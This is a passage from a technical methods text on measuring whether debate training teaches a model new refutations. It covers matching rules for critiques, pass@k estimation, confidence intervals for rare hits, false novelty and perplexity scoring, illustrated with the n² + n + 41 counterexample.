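Once the target is valid, the tester has to decide how similar another critique must be to count as a match. The table shows three possible levels of similarity, with invented match rates for a base model. With a budget of 8,192 attempts, the threshold is about one in 2,700.

| Level | What counts as a match | Base model's rate | Within reach? |
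|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | The trained debater's exact text | 1 in 10^15 | No |
| Same counterexample | Any text showing that the formula fails at n = 40 | 1 in 20,000 | No |
| Same type of argument | Any correct counterexample, such as n = 41, which gives 41 × 43 | 1 in 500 | Yes |

If training makes the n = 40 critique common, the change counts as expansion when refutations are grouped by counterexample, but as sharpening when they are grouped by type.

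Requiring two refutations to have the same wording is nearly always too strict. If a critique has 50 tokens and the model assigns each token a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about one in 10^15, even if the model often makes the same argument in other words.

The type of argument can be too loose. Of the hundred values from n = 0 to 99, 14 give a composite number, so a critic that names a value at random will be right 14 percent of the time. The type also leaves out some valid refutations. A critique could refute the claim without a counterexample by pointing out that no non-constant polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives a prime for every n.

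The right level depends on the question. If the question is whether the base model could have exposed the false claim, any valid refutation counts, including the one about polynomials in general. If the question is whether training taught the model to look for values that make the expression factor, n = 40 and n = 41 should count together, because in each case 41 divides both n(n + 1) and the constant term, 41. A lucky guess of n = 65, which gives 61 × 71, should not count.

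Published instructions for grouping solutions differ in the same way. The prompt in *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) tells a language model to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct and to ignore differences in sub-steps. It would probably put all three counterexamples in one group. The prompt in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) groups solutions by their underlying mathematical mechanism, usually putting two together if one sentence can explain why both work. It would probably group n = 40 with n = 41 and put n = 65 elsewhere. Neither prompt is wrong. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) acknowledges that whether two proofs take the same approach depends on how closely one reads them, and that several groupings may be valid.

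The tester should fix the level at which arguments are compared before sampling. Suppose the base model's critiques include n = 41 but not n = 40. A tester who hoped to find expansion could plausibly decide that these are different arguments, and one who hoped to find sharpening could plausibly decide that they are the same. Writing the rule down first, with a few borderline examples, prevents this. The tester can also choose two levels in advance and report the results for both.

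### Grouping by embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar texts similar lists. To group critiques, the software computes an embedding for each one, measures the distance between every pair of embeddings, usually as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and links the pairs that are closer than a chosen cut-off. This takes little enough compute to run on millions of critiques.

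McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared embeddings with human judgement on 131 questions with several correct answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth". They sampled 100 short answers to every question, and one person sorted them by meaning. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, embeddings agreed with that person on 82 percent of answer pairs with a cut-off of 0.05, and on 66 percent with a cut-off of 0.15. Debate critiques are longer and all discuss the same claim, so the best cut-off for them could be quite different.

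The main difficulty is telling apart critiques that share a topic but make different arguments. "The formula fails at n = 40" is true and "the formula fails at n = 39" is false (39 gives the prime 1,601), yet the two sentences differ only in the number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well embeddings preserve such differences. It used 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns more than 15 percent of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The question's embedding should be closer to the embedding of the correct answer. Across 13 embedding models and several number formats, it was closer 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The task requires comparing sizes, which is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, so embeddings might do better at separating 39 from 40. Still, relying on them to identify which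 counterexample a critique uses would be unwise. They are better suited to removing near-duplicates before a more careful method compares the rest.

### Grouping by two-way entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. Two texts have the same meaning if each entails the other. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about an answer. It groups sampled answers that entail each other, then calculates how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

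The procedure starts a group with the first text. It then compares each new text with the existing groups, using a classifier or a language model to check whether the new text and a text from the group entail each other. If they do, the new text joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts a new one. On the same short answers, McCabe and colleagues found that this procedure agreed with the human sorting on 84 or 85 percent of pairs, depending on the classifier, which is only slightly better than embeddings with a good cut-off.

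Requiring two critiques to entail each other can separate critiques that share a refutation if one of them adds another objection. Suppose one critique contains only the objection that n² + n + 41 is not prime at n = 40, and another adds the objection that the solution contains no proof. The second entails the first, but not the reverse, so they go into separate groups. To count a known refutation, it is better to test only whether each critique entails the statement "n² + n + 41 is not prime at n = 40", so that extra objections don't affect the result.

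Entailment is also an awkward notion in mathematics because every true theorem follows logically from any other statement. For example, if both statements are true, "n = 40 is a counterexample" entails "n = 41 is a counterexample". Classifiers trained on everyday sentences don't usually reason this way, but a language model that works out the arithmetic might. The instructions should limit the judgment to what the critique states, not what someone could prove from it.

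Errors can also combine to merge groups that should be separate. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it and at least one existing member entail each other. With a lenient classifier, a critique that mentions both 40 and 41 could link the critiques that use only 40 to those that use only 41. The study therefore adds a step that breaks up large groups. Two people also rated the quality of 100 groupings for the study. Their ratings correlated at only 0.44, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what a good group is.

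### Matching arguments to key points

Argument mining, the study of how to extract arguments from text automatically, has a method closer to what a debate test needs. It starts from a list of key points, short statements such as "child vaccination saves lives". A trained model scores how well each argument fits each key point, and pairs that score above a cut-off count as matches. A debate test could use "the formula fails at n = 40" as a key point and score every sampled critique against it.

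Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, trained such scorers on the public dataset ArgKP21, which has 27,519 pairs of arguments and key points, each labeled as matching or not. They also prompted a language model to count how many reference key points a set of summaries covers. Its scores correlated with human scores at up to 0.77, while the human annotators correlated with one another at about 0.70. These correlations are for whole sets of summaries, so a matcher could do well on them and still get many individual pairs wrong.

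The labels in ArgKP21 are unreliable. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, asked annotators to recheck the test portion. They thought only 68 percent of the arguments assigned to a key point expressed its reasoning, compared with 86 percent when a language model wrote its own key points and grouped the arguments. The original key points also mix general and specific claims. "Child vaccination saves lives" appears alongside "routine child vaccinations should be mandatory to prevent virus/disease spreading", although one annotator considered the second to be part of the first. The annotators judged nearly half of the key points redundant. A list for a debate test would have the same problem if it included both "has a counterexample" and "fails at n = 40".

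### A language model with written instructions

The most flexible matcher is a language model that reads the claim, the target refutation and one sampled critique, and answers yes or no. For the middle level in the table, the prompt could instruct it to answer yes if the critique states, in any wording, that the formula fails at n = 40. It should answer no if the critique names only other values, mentions 40 as a value that works, or suggests that some large counterexample must exist without naming one. It should ignore any other objections. Asking it to quote the decisive sentence makes its answers quicker to check.

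Comparing one critique at a time with a fixed target is safer than asking a model to sort a whole batch. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* had a language model group all the solutions to a problem, then regroup smaller subsets of them. The two groupings agreed on about 88 percent of pairs, so for roughly one pair in eight, the decision depended on which other solutions were in the batch. Even a model that put every solution in one group would score 100 percent, because the agreement rate measures only consistency.

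Recent tests of one-at-a-time matching are encouraging. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) studies whether models can predict a user's next edit request, and uses a language model to judge whether the predicted request would produce the same edit as the real one. The model judged each of 100 pairs three times, and its majority verdict matched a person's on 93 of them. It matched in 95 percent of the unanimous cases but in only two of the four split ones.

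*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is closer to debate. Models reviewed claims with a known flaw, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided whether each review had identified that flaw or only raised other concerns. An author independently labelled 100 of the reviews and agreed with Claude on 95. In the other five, the review had identified the flaw but Claude failed to recognise it.

Liu and Böhme had their matcher check both the cause of the vulnerability and the conditions under which it does harm. The matcher came from a different model family than the model that wrote the reports, because models tend to favor their own family's output. They then checked every match by hand. A debate test can use all of these methods, although the base model and the trained debater will always belong to the same family.

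### How a matcher's errors change the counts

These accuracies come from samples in which matches were common. When a base model rarely produces the refutation, nearly all of its sampled critiques are non-matches, so even a small rate of false matches can far outnumber the true ones.

Let r be the matcher's recall, the share of true matches that it accepts, and let f be its false-match rate, the share of non-matches that it accepts. If the base model makes the refutation with probability p, the expected share of accepted critiques is

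rp + f(1 − p)

Suppose 1 in 20,000 critiques makes the same argument as the refutation (p), and the matcher accepts 90 percent of true matches (r) and 0.1 percent of non-matches (f). Among 10,000 critiques, it then accepts about 10 false matches and, on average, 0.45 true ones, so the share of critiques it accepts is 21 times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction for this. In the notation used here, a measured share m gives the estimate

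p = (m − f) / (r − f)

The tester estimates r and f from human-labelled examples. Lee and colleagues also show how to include the uncertainty from those examples in the final confidence interval. This works well when p is large, but not for rare refutations. With 1,000 labelled non-matches and a true f of 0.1 percent, the standard error of f is also about 0.1 percentage points, which is 20 times the 0.005 percent rate the tester is trying to measure.

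So someone has to review every hit. Ten are easy to check, but the number grows quickly with the false-match rate:

| False-match rate | False hits in 10,000 critiques | Labelled non-matches needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 60 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3,000 |

The last column is calculated for a matcher that makes no false matches on those examples, using the same bound as for zero hits. Even then, a small validation set leaves the false-match rate uncertain. The matcher in *Trust, but Don't Verify* made no false matches on 56 reviews that had missed the flaw, but its false-match rate could still be about 5 percent.

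Reviewing the hits removes false matches but cannot recover missed ones. Each true match now has only a probability r of being found, so k misses have probability (1 − rp)^k, and the zero-hit bound becomes

p ≤ −ln ζ / (rk)

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the matcher found 39 of the 44 reviews that had identified the flaw, a recall of 89 percent. That recall would raise the limit for 8,192 attempts from about one in 2,700 to one in 2,400, which hardly matters. A recall of 50 percent would double the limit. Since recall is an estimate, a cautious tester would use the lower end of its confidence interval.

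The formula also assumes that the matcher's recall is the same on the base model's critiques as on the labelled ones. Suppose the labelled critiques all come from the trained debater, which always writes "take n = 40", and the matcher recognises every one. The base model might write "one less than 41" or give the value in the middle of a messy calculation, and the matcher could miss most of these. One solution is to tell the base model the counterexample and ask it to write critiques that use it. These don't count towards p₀, but they provide true matches in the base model's style. The non-matches should include a random sample of the base model's ordinary critiques, to estimate f, and near misses such as n = 39 and n = 41, to find weaknesses in the matcher's instructions.

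At least two people should label the same examples without seeing the matcher's answers or knowing which model wrote each critique. If they often disagree, the rule is unclear and no matcher can follow it reliably. *HUME* (2025) compared people with embedding models on grouping tasks, using a score where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. Two annotators scored 0.91 when grouping cities, 0.42 for Reddit discussions and almost 0 for scientific papers. A rule about a specific counterexample should be easier to apply than one about a paper's subject, but a rule about "the same gap in the proof" might not be.

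It helps to search in stages. For the polynomial, a program can first select every critique that contains "40", "forty" or "41²", though many of these won't make the argument. A language model then reads those, and a person checks any that it accepts in at least one of three votes. The person should also read a random sample of the critiques the program left out, in case the refutation appears in a form nobody thought of.

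### When a new group is not a new argument

Some studies measure what share of the trained model's outputs have no match among the base model's samples, instead of looking for a particular target output. Zhai and colleagues did this for the sequences of search queries their models used to answer questions. They found that 83.9 percent of the trained model's sequences for a problem appeared in none of the base model's 64 attempts at it. They still concluded from their other measurements that training mainly shifted probability among strategies the base model already had.

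Much of that 83.9 percent could come from the small sample. The base model produced about 40 different sequences in 64 attempts, so on average at least 16 appeared only once, since with fewer the total would exceed 64. The Good–Turing estimate, which McCabe and colleagues use to allow for unseen meanings, says that the chance of the next attempt giving something new is the share of attempts whose result appeared only once. Here that share is at least 25 percent, and it could be far higher. A second batch from the same base model would therefore contain many unmatched sequences even without training. A control would be to draw that second batch and compare the two percentages.

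The comparison also came close to requiring identical wording, since it counted two sequences as different if they phrased a query differently. Looser matching can miss matches too. For one topic, Shi and Cocarascu had annotators recheck the arguments that ArgKP21 lists as matching no key point, and only a third really matched none. If a debate test had the same error rate, two thirds of its apparently new arguments would be old ones that the matcher had missed.

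An unmatched group is best treated as a set of candidate new arguments. The tester can check that its critiques are valid, write a rule for identifying the argument they make, and sample the base model again with a larger budget, looking for that argument specifically. The new samples matter because the argument looked new based on the first batch.

The base model's unmatched critiques are also worth reading, because they may refute the claim in a different way. Liu and Böhme read the first report that their method produced for each of the 50 functions. Of these, 23 described the known vulnerability, 14 described a different but real vulnerability, and 13 were false alarms. Similarly, a base model that never mentions n = 40 may refute the claim with n = 44, which gives 43 × 47. The trained debater's argument would then be new, but the base model could already refute the claim.

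## Sampling the base model for the refutation

Once the target refutation and matching rule are written down, the most direct test is to sample the base model many times in the critic's role and count how often it makes the same argument. These counts are usually very small, which makes them easy to misinterpret in several ways.

### From a frozen debate to a count

The tester cuts the debate off just before the refuting speech, removes any private reasoning that led up to it, and has the base model write that speech n times. A person then checks the matcher's hits. If c of the n speeches contain the refutation, the simplest estimate of p₀ is c/n.

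Where to cut is less obvious if the refutation came late in the debate. Suppose the trained debater first asked whether Alice had tried values that make n² + n + 41 factor, and named n = 40 only in its next speech. A base model that takes over at the second speech has already been given half of the argument. It is then worth also cutting before the critic's first speech and letting the base model play the critic from there against the same opponent. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes deliberately giving the base model the first few steps of a correct solution and recording how often it completes the rest. This can show where the base model gets stuck, but a completion that started from a hint doesn't count towards p₀.

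The samples also have to be independent, an assumption that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) identifies as critical to the standard formula. Asking for twenty different critiques in one reply violates it, because each critique depends on the ones before it. Reusing a random seed also violates it, since it may produce the same critique repeatedly.

A similar test exists for scientific papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) had models look for known errors in papers and counted how many of eight independent runs detected each error. These errors correspond to the flaw in Alice's solution.

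### Estimating pass@k from the hits

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that nearly everyone now uses:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If k of the n samples are picked at random, the fraction is the probability that all of them are misses, so one minus the fraction is the probability of at least one hit.

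Suppose 2 of 1,000 base critiques make the refutation, and the budget of interest is 100 attempts. The first hit falls outside a random pick of 100 with probability 900/1,000. Given that, the second also falls outside with probability 899/999. The product is 0.810, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.190. (Multiplying such fractions one by one also avoids the enormous numbers that C(1,000, 100) would involve.)

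The estimator of Chen, Tworek and colleagues is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times. Putting c/n into the formula for independent attempts instead gives 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 = 0.181 here, but this method's estimates are slightly too low on average. As p rises, the chance of missing k times, (1 − p)^k, falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Underestimating p therefore raises that chance by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it, so the errors don't cancel.

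A single estimate can still be far off. With n = k = 100, the unbiased estimate is 1 if any sample hits and 0 otherwise, whatever the true value. The formula also requires k ≤ n, so 1,000 samples are not enough to estimate pass@8,192 without further assumptions.

### How uncertain a small count is

With only two hits, the difference between 0.190 and 0.181 hardly matters. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval for p contains every value that gives at least a 2.5 percent chance of c or more hits and at least a 2.5 percent chance of c or fewer. For 2 hits in 1,000, it runs from 0.00024 to 0.0072, or from about one in 4,100 to one in 140. Putting both ends into the formula for independent attempts gives the interval for pass@100.

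| Hits in 1,000 samples | Estimated pass@100 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.003 to 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.15 to 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.38 to 0.84 |

The textbook interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, fails here. For 2 hits in 1,000 it runs from about −0.0008 to 0.0048, and for no hits it has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for small datasets and describes a Bayesian alternative. The tester starts from a prior distribution over p, updates it on the hits and misses, and converts the result into error bars for pass@k. With a uniform prior, 2 hits in 1,000 give a range for p from 0.0006 to 0.0072. The upper end matches that of the exact interval, but the lower end is more than twice as high, so with so few hits the prior noticeably affects the result. A uniform prior is also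 an odd choice for this problem because it implies, before any sampling, a 99 percent chance that the base model makes the refutation more than once in 100 attempts.

Sample sizes recommended for benchmarks can be too small for a single refutation. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing at least 2k to 4k samples, which is reasonable when the final score averages over many problems, but a single refutation offers no such averaging. If p is around 1/(2k), the standard error of pass@k is about 0.32 with 2k samples and 0.22 with 4k. The eight runs in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* are also too few for a precise estimate on one error. If one of the eight runs detects an error, the estimated pass@4 for that error is 0.5, with an exact interval from 0.01 to 0.95.

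### How many samples to draw

Turned around, the bound for zero hits gives the sample size: a 95 percent chance of at least one hit takes about 3/p samples. If the tester wants to detect refutations that the base model makes once in 10,000 attempts, that means 30,000 samples. At the one cent per call that Arcadia Alignment paid, they would cost about $300. (A matcher that misses some true hits raises the number in proportion.)

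One hit establishes that the base model can make the argument, which may be all the tester needs, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model does so. A single hit in 30,000 samples is compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. With five hits, the top of the range is only about seven times the bottom. A 95 percent chance of getting at least five hits requires about 9.2/p samples, where p is the true hit rate, or 92,000 samples if p is one in 10,000.

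The tester should decide in advance when to stop. Sampling until the first hit and then reporting one divided by the number of samples gives an estimate that is too high on average. For p = 0.0001, it is about nine times too high, because runs with an early hit pull the average up. A tester who prefers to stop on hits can choose the number of hits beforehand, say five, and use the unbiased estimate (5 − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of samples drawn.

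### What a failure rules out at common budgets

Published studies tend to use the same few sample sizes. The table gives the chance that no sample contains the refutation, for refutations of three frequencies.

| Samples | Refutation made 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 256 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 1,024 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 8,192 | practically 0 | 0.03% | 44% |

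A failure at 64 therefore only shows that the base model doesn't make the argument routinely. Qu's experiments show the risk of concluding more. Small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string and adding three to its first digit, but never practised combining them. Three such models, given 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, solved none. Reinforcement learning then didn't help the two Qwen models, but it raised the Gemma model's success rate on a single attempt to 48 percent, averaged over three runs. Qu later found in the logs that before this training, the Gemma model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts.

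If those were six successes in 128,000 attempts, the rate was about one in 21,000, and the 9,600 attempts on the test problems had a 64 percent chance of producing no successes. The zero was therefore unsurprising, and training still had rare successes to reinforce. A debate test can go wrong in the same way if it samples one debate while the training run sampled thousands of others where a similar argument would have won.

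In 256 samples, a refutation that appears once in 100 attempts would probably show up, but one that appears once in 1,000 probably wouldn't. Finding no refutation in 1,024 samples rules out the once-in-100 rate, but once in 1,000 remains quite possible. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 samples on small, hard sets of competition problems and 128 on several larger benchmarks, so "the base model fails" meant different things in the same study. Even 8,192 samples are almost as likely to miss a refutation that appears once in 10,000 attempts as to find it. If the training run sampled a million critiques of similar claims, it could have produced that refutation about a hundred times.

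A failure to find the refutation also applies only to the sampling settings used. For one of the coding models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps only when there are many attempts. A large sample at a low temperature may be mostly repetition.

Failing to sample a refutation from the base model is more convincing evidence if the same setup succeeds on controls. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed a model through training and found 33 problems that it solved at step 50 but not at step 275, with 320 samples per problem. The researchers then drew up to 2,048 new samples per problem at step 275 and recovered none of the 33. They also tested 33 matched problems that the model had solved at both steps, and recovered all of them within 64 samples. These controls make it unlikely that a broken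 prompt or grader caused the failures. In a debate test, the controls could be refutations of similar length and difficulty that the base model is known to make.

### When chance makes an argument look new

Suppose that training changed nothing, and both models make a particular argument with probability 0.01 per sample. The tester draws 64 samples from each. The base model misses the argument every time with probability 0.99^64 = 0.526, and the trained debater makes it at least once with probability 1 − 0.526 = 0.474. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 percent that only the trained debater makes the argument, which would look like something it learned in training even with perfect matching.

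Drawing more samples from both models doesn't solve this. If each model has a chance x of missing an argument in all its samples, the chance of a false novelty is x(1 − x), which peaks at 25 percent when x is one half. With 64 samples from each model, the peak occurs for arguments that appear once in 93 attempts, and with 8,192 it occurs for those that appear once in 11,800. Larger samples move the problem to rarer arguments, and there may be many of them.

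Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, using eight samples per problem. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by resampling them or reading the solutions. The result held up for only five of them (3.5 percent).

One remedy is to sample the base model more heavily than the trained debater. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) used 256 samples per problem for the base model and 64 for each trained one. This lowers the worst-case chance of a false novelty from 25 to 8 percent. With 8,192 base samples against 64 trained ones, the chance is 0.3 percent.

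It also helps to require the trained debater to repeat itself. Suppose each model has 64 samples and the two batches contain h hits in total. If training changed nothing, each hit is equally likely to fall in either batch, so the chance that all of them come from the trained debater is

C(64, h) / C(128, h)

If the base model and the trained debater produced the refutation at the same rate and were sampled equally often, the chance that every hit came from the debater would be 50 percent for one hit, 2.9 percent for five and 0.07 percent for ten. This calculation, a case of Fisher's exact test, doesn't require knowing the rate. In one version of the analysis, Yang uses a stricter rule and counts a problem only if the model that solves it succeeds in at least half of its samples. That rule is reasonable for a refutation that training is supposed to have made common.

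### Fresh samples after selection

The target refutation is usually picked from a transcript because it was striking or because it won. The speech containing it shows that the trained debater can make the argument, but counting that speech as a hit would inflate p₁. The same applies to any other samples used to choose the target.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows how much selecting problems by observed success can inflate a success rate. The researchers selected eight problems that the base model and an RL-trained model both failed in all 16 attempts, but that a third system, RL-REPLACE, solved at least once. RL-REPLACE succeeded in 12 of its 128 attempts, or 9.4 percent. It could not have scored below 6.25 percent, because every selected problem had at least one success in 16 attempts. With 256 samples per problem, its accuracy was 3.6 percent. The researchers therefore do not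 count these problems as evidence that RL-REPLACE goes beyond the other model's reach.

The remedy is to choose with one set of samples and measure with another. In one analysis, Yang used four of the eight samples to select problems and the other four to score them. A debate tester can choose the refutation, write the matching rule, and then draw new samples from both models at the same frozen point. An effect can remain when measured this way, as it did for the 33 lost problems in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*.

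### Gains, losses and many refutations at once

Chance is as likely to produce a false loss as a false gain. In the example with a probability of 0.01, there is another 25 percent chance that only the base model shows the argument. A tester who examines many refutations can therefore use the losses to estimate roughly how many of the gains are noise. Yang accounts for this by measuring new ability as the trained model's success rate on problems the base model left unsolved, minus the base model's success rate on problems the trained model left unsolved.

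The results of Zhai and colleagues look weaker in this light. Their 64-attempt test covered three sets of 100 problems. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, the trained model gained three problems and lost three. On each of the two sets of search questions it gained five and lost one, and Zhai and colleagues present the result on the second set as the clearest sign of expansion. But if gains and losses were equally likely, a split of at least five to one in favor of gains would occur 11 percent of the time. Pooling the two sets gives a split of ten to two, and a split at least that favorable would occur 2 percent of the time. That is fair evidence that training changed the model's performance on search questions in some way, but not evidence about any particular one of the ten problems gained. On the questions that needed two dependent searches, the gain also came mostly in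 the last 150 steps of training. The model solved 77 before training, 78 when 150 steps remained, and 81 at the end.

A list of refutations taken only from the trained debater's best speeches can't include any that it lost in training. To count those losses, the tester also has to run the procedure in reverse, picking refutations from the base model's critiques and looking for them in the trained debater's.

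Testing many refutations also produces some impressive results by luck. Suppose a tester draws 64 samples from each model and examines 200 refutations that both models make once in 100 attempts. About 50 will appear only in the trained debater's samples. Fisher's test removes most of these, but at the usual 5 percent level it could still let through up to ten of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.00025. A refutation that never appears in the base model's samples must then appear in at least 12 of the trained debater's. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the results from the smallest p-value up, finds the last one whose p-value is at most its rank times 0.05/200, and accepts everything up to that point. If 20 refutations each appeared in eight of the trained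 debater's samples and none of the base model's, all 20 would pass.

The number of tests includes every prompt, temperature and matching rule that the tester tried before settling on the one in the report.

### Why averages over debates hide single refutations

Most studies report pass@k averaged over a benchmark, which can hide changes on individual problems. On Zhai and colleagues' mathematics problems, both models scored 0.84 with 64 attempts, but six problems were solved by only one of them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems through training. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number that had been solvable no longer were. The average at large k can therefore fall even when training brings some new problems within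 the model's reach.

An average of p across refutations is just as uninformative about a single one. Suppose the base model's probability of making each of 100 refutations averages 0.01. If every refutation has that probability, 64 attempts will turn up 47 of them on average. If the model always makes one and never makes the other 99, 64 attempts will turn up only that one.

Averages are still the right tool for the broader question of what debate training usually does, but precision then depends mainly on the number of debates. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average success rate over M tasks, with N attempts at each, into two parts:

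Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

Here ρ is the success probability on one debate and τ² is the variance of ρ between debates. Taking more samples per debate shrinks only the second term. With 20 debates, a τ of 0.1 and 1,000 samples per debate, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and it would still be about 2.2 with a million samples per debate. The formula assumes that the debates are drawn independently from the population of interest, so it does not apply to a set handpicked for impressive refutations.

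### Lucky hits and correct arguments

Pass@k gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and such answers become likely with many attempts. For example, answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average and would have a pass@1,024 of 64 percent.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K to deal with this. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The metric uses the estimator above but replaces c with d, the number of samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct:

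CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model check each chain several times. They report results under three rules, which accept a chain if any, most or all of the checks approve it. On AIME problems, the base model caught up with the trained one in ordinary pass@K as K grew, but it stayed behind in CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024. The difference was less apparent on easier sets.

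The choice of rule matters a lot when correct reasoning is rare. Suppose the checker wrongly approves a flawed chain 10 percent of the time. With three independent checks, the "any" rule accepts 27 percent of flawed chains, the majority rule 2.8 percent and the "all" rule 0.1 percent. But checks by the same model on the same text are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misses a subtle error once will often miss it again. Wen and colleagues confirmed some judgments on the hardest problems by hand and acknowledge that the checker is fallible.

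Yue and colleagues found less guessing when they read every chain that led to a correct answer on the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, they first removed questions that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. Among the hardest of those, the base model had a valid chain for five of six and the trained model for four. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a manually checked random sample. These checks make it hard to dismiss the base models' successes as guesses in general, but six AIME questions are too few to settle the disagreement on the problems where Wen and colleagues see the largest gap.

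In debate, the judge reads the reasoning too, so a good matching rule already excludes critiques whose stated argument is wrong. A lucky guess can still match, because a critique may read exactly the same whether the model found n = 40 by trying numbers at random or by factoring.

The tester can therefore report two counts. If 12 of 1,000 base critiques correctly refute the claim using n = 40, but only 2 of those 12 find it by looking for a factorisation, the estimated pass@100 is 0.72 for exposing the flaw and 0.19 for exposing it by that method. The main evidence for the second count is the private reasoning, so the tester has to save it along with the speeches.

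## Scoring the refutation's likelihood under the base model

If the refutation never appears among the samples, the tester learns only an upper limit on how often the base model produces it. The tester can also calculate how likely the base model was to write the trained debater's speech, which contains the refutation, word for word. This takes less compute than sampling a single critique, but it gives the probability of only one wording, and the tester wants the probability that the base model makes the argument in any wording.

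### From token probabilities to perplexity

The tester gives the base model the debate up to the refuting speech, followed by the speech itself, and runs the model once over the whole text. At each position, instead of drawing the next token, the software looks up the probability of the one that the trained debater wrote, then moves on with that token in place, whatever the base model would have preferred. Researchers call this teacher forcing. For a speech y of T tokens after a transcript x, the log of its total probability is

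log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Adding logs avoids multiplying hundreds of small numbers until the computer rounds the product to zero. Perplexity turns the same sum into an average per token:

perplexity = exp(−log P(y | x) / T)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 1.5 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was two thirds, so the model predicted most of the text well.

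A model may almost never write a given text, even one with low perplexity. The probability of the whole text is its perplexity raised to the power −T, where T is the number of tokens, so a 120-token speech with a perplexity of 1.5 has a probability of 1.5^(−120), or about 7 × 10⁻²². At a billion speeches a second, the base model would take about 43,000 years on average to produce that exact speech.

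A difference in length can also make the speech with higher perplexity the more probable one. A 20-token speech with a perplexity of 3 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the base model is about 400 billion times more likely to write it than the 120-token speech, which has a lower perplexity.

The tester should score the exact tokens the debater produced, because retokenizing the text may split it differently. The tester should also use the same temperature and any cut-off as in the sampling test.

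### How much one wording can prove

The probability of an argument group is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it, so the probability of any one text is a lower bound, which can be far below the total. Suppose the 120-token speech has 60 places where the base model is equally likely to choose either of two interchangeable words. That makes 2^60 wordings, each with a probability of 7 × 10⁻²². Their combined probability is about one in 1,200, which is within reach at a budget of 8,192 attempts.

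A high probability for one wording would show that the argument is within the base model's reach, but a tiny one doesn't show that it is out of reach. Only short texts can score high enough. At a perplexity of 1.5, a text longer than 19 tokens falls below the threshold for 8,192 attempts. It helps to stop scoring once the argument is complete, because any speech that begins this way will normally count as a match. Adding the probabilities of several distinct wordings also raises the lower bound on the argument's probability, but a thousand equally likely wordings raise it only a thousandfold.

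Perplexity avoids the problem of length but is hard to interpret for other reasons. A high value may come from style. If debate training taught the critic to write in capitals or to open every speech with the same phrase, those tokens could raise the perplexity even if the base model was likely to produce the same argument. Figures from Wu and colleagues suggest how large this effect can be. On AIME 2024 problems that their base model could not solve before or after reinforcement learning, the base model had a perplexity of 1.82 on reasoning by DeepSeek's R1, whose writing it had been trained on, and 8.76 on reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4. R1 and Claude may have reasoned differently, but the base model's training on R1's writing is the obvious explanation for the gap.

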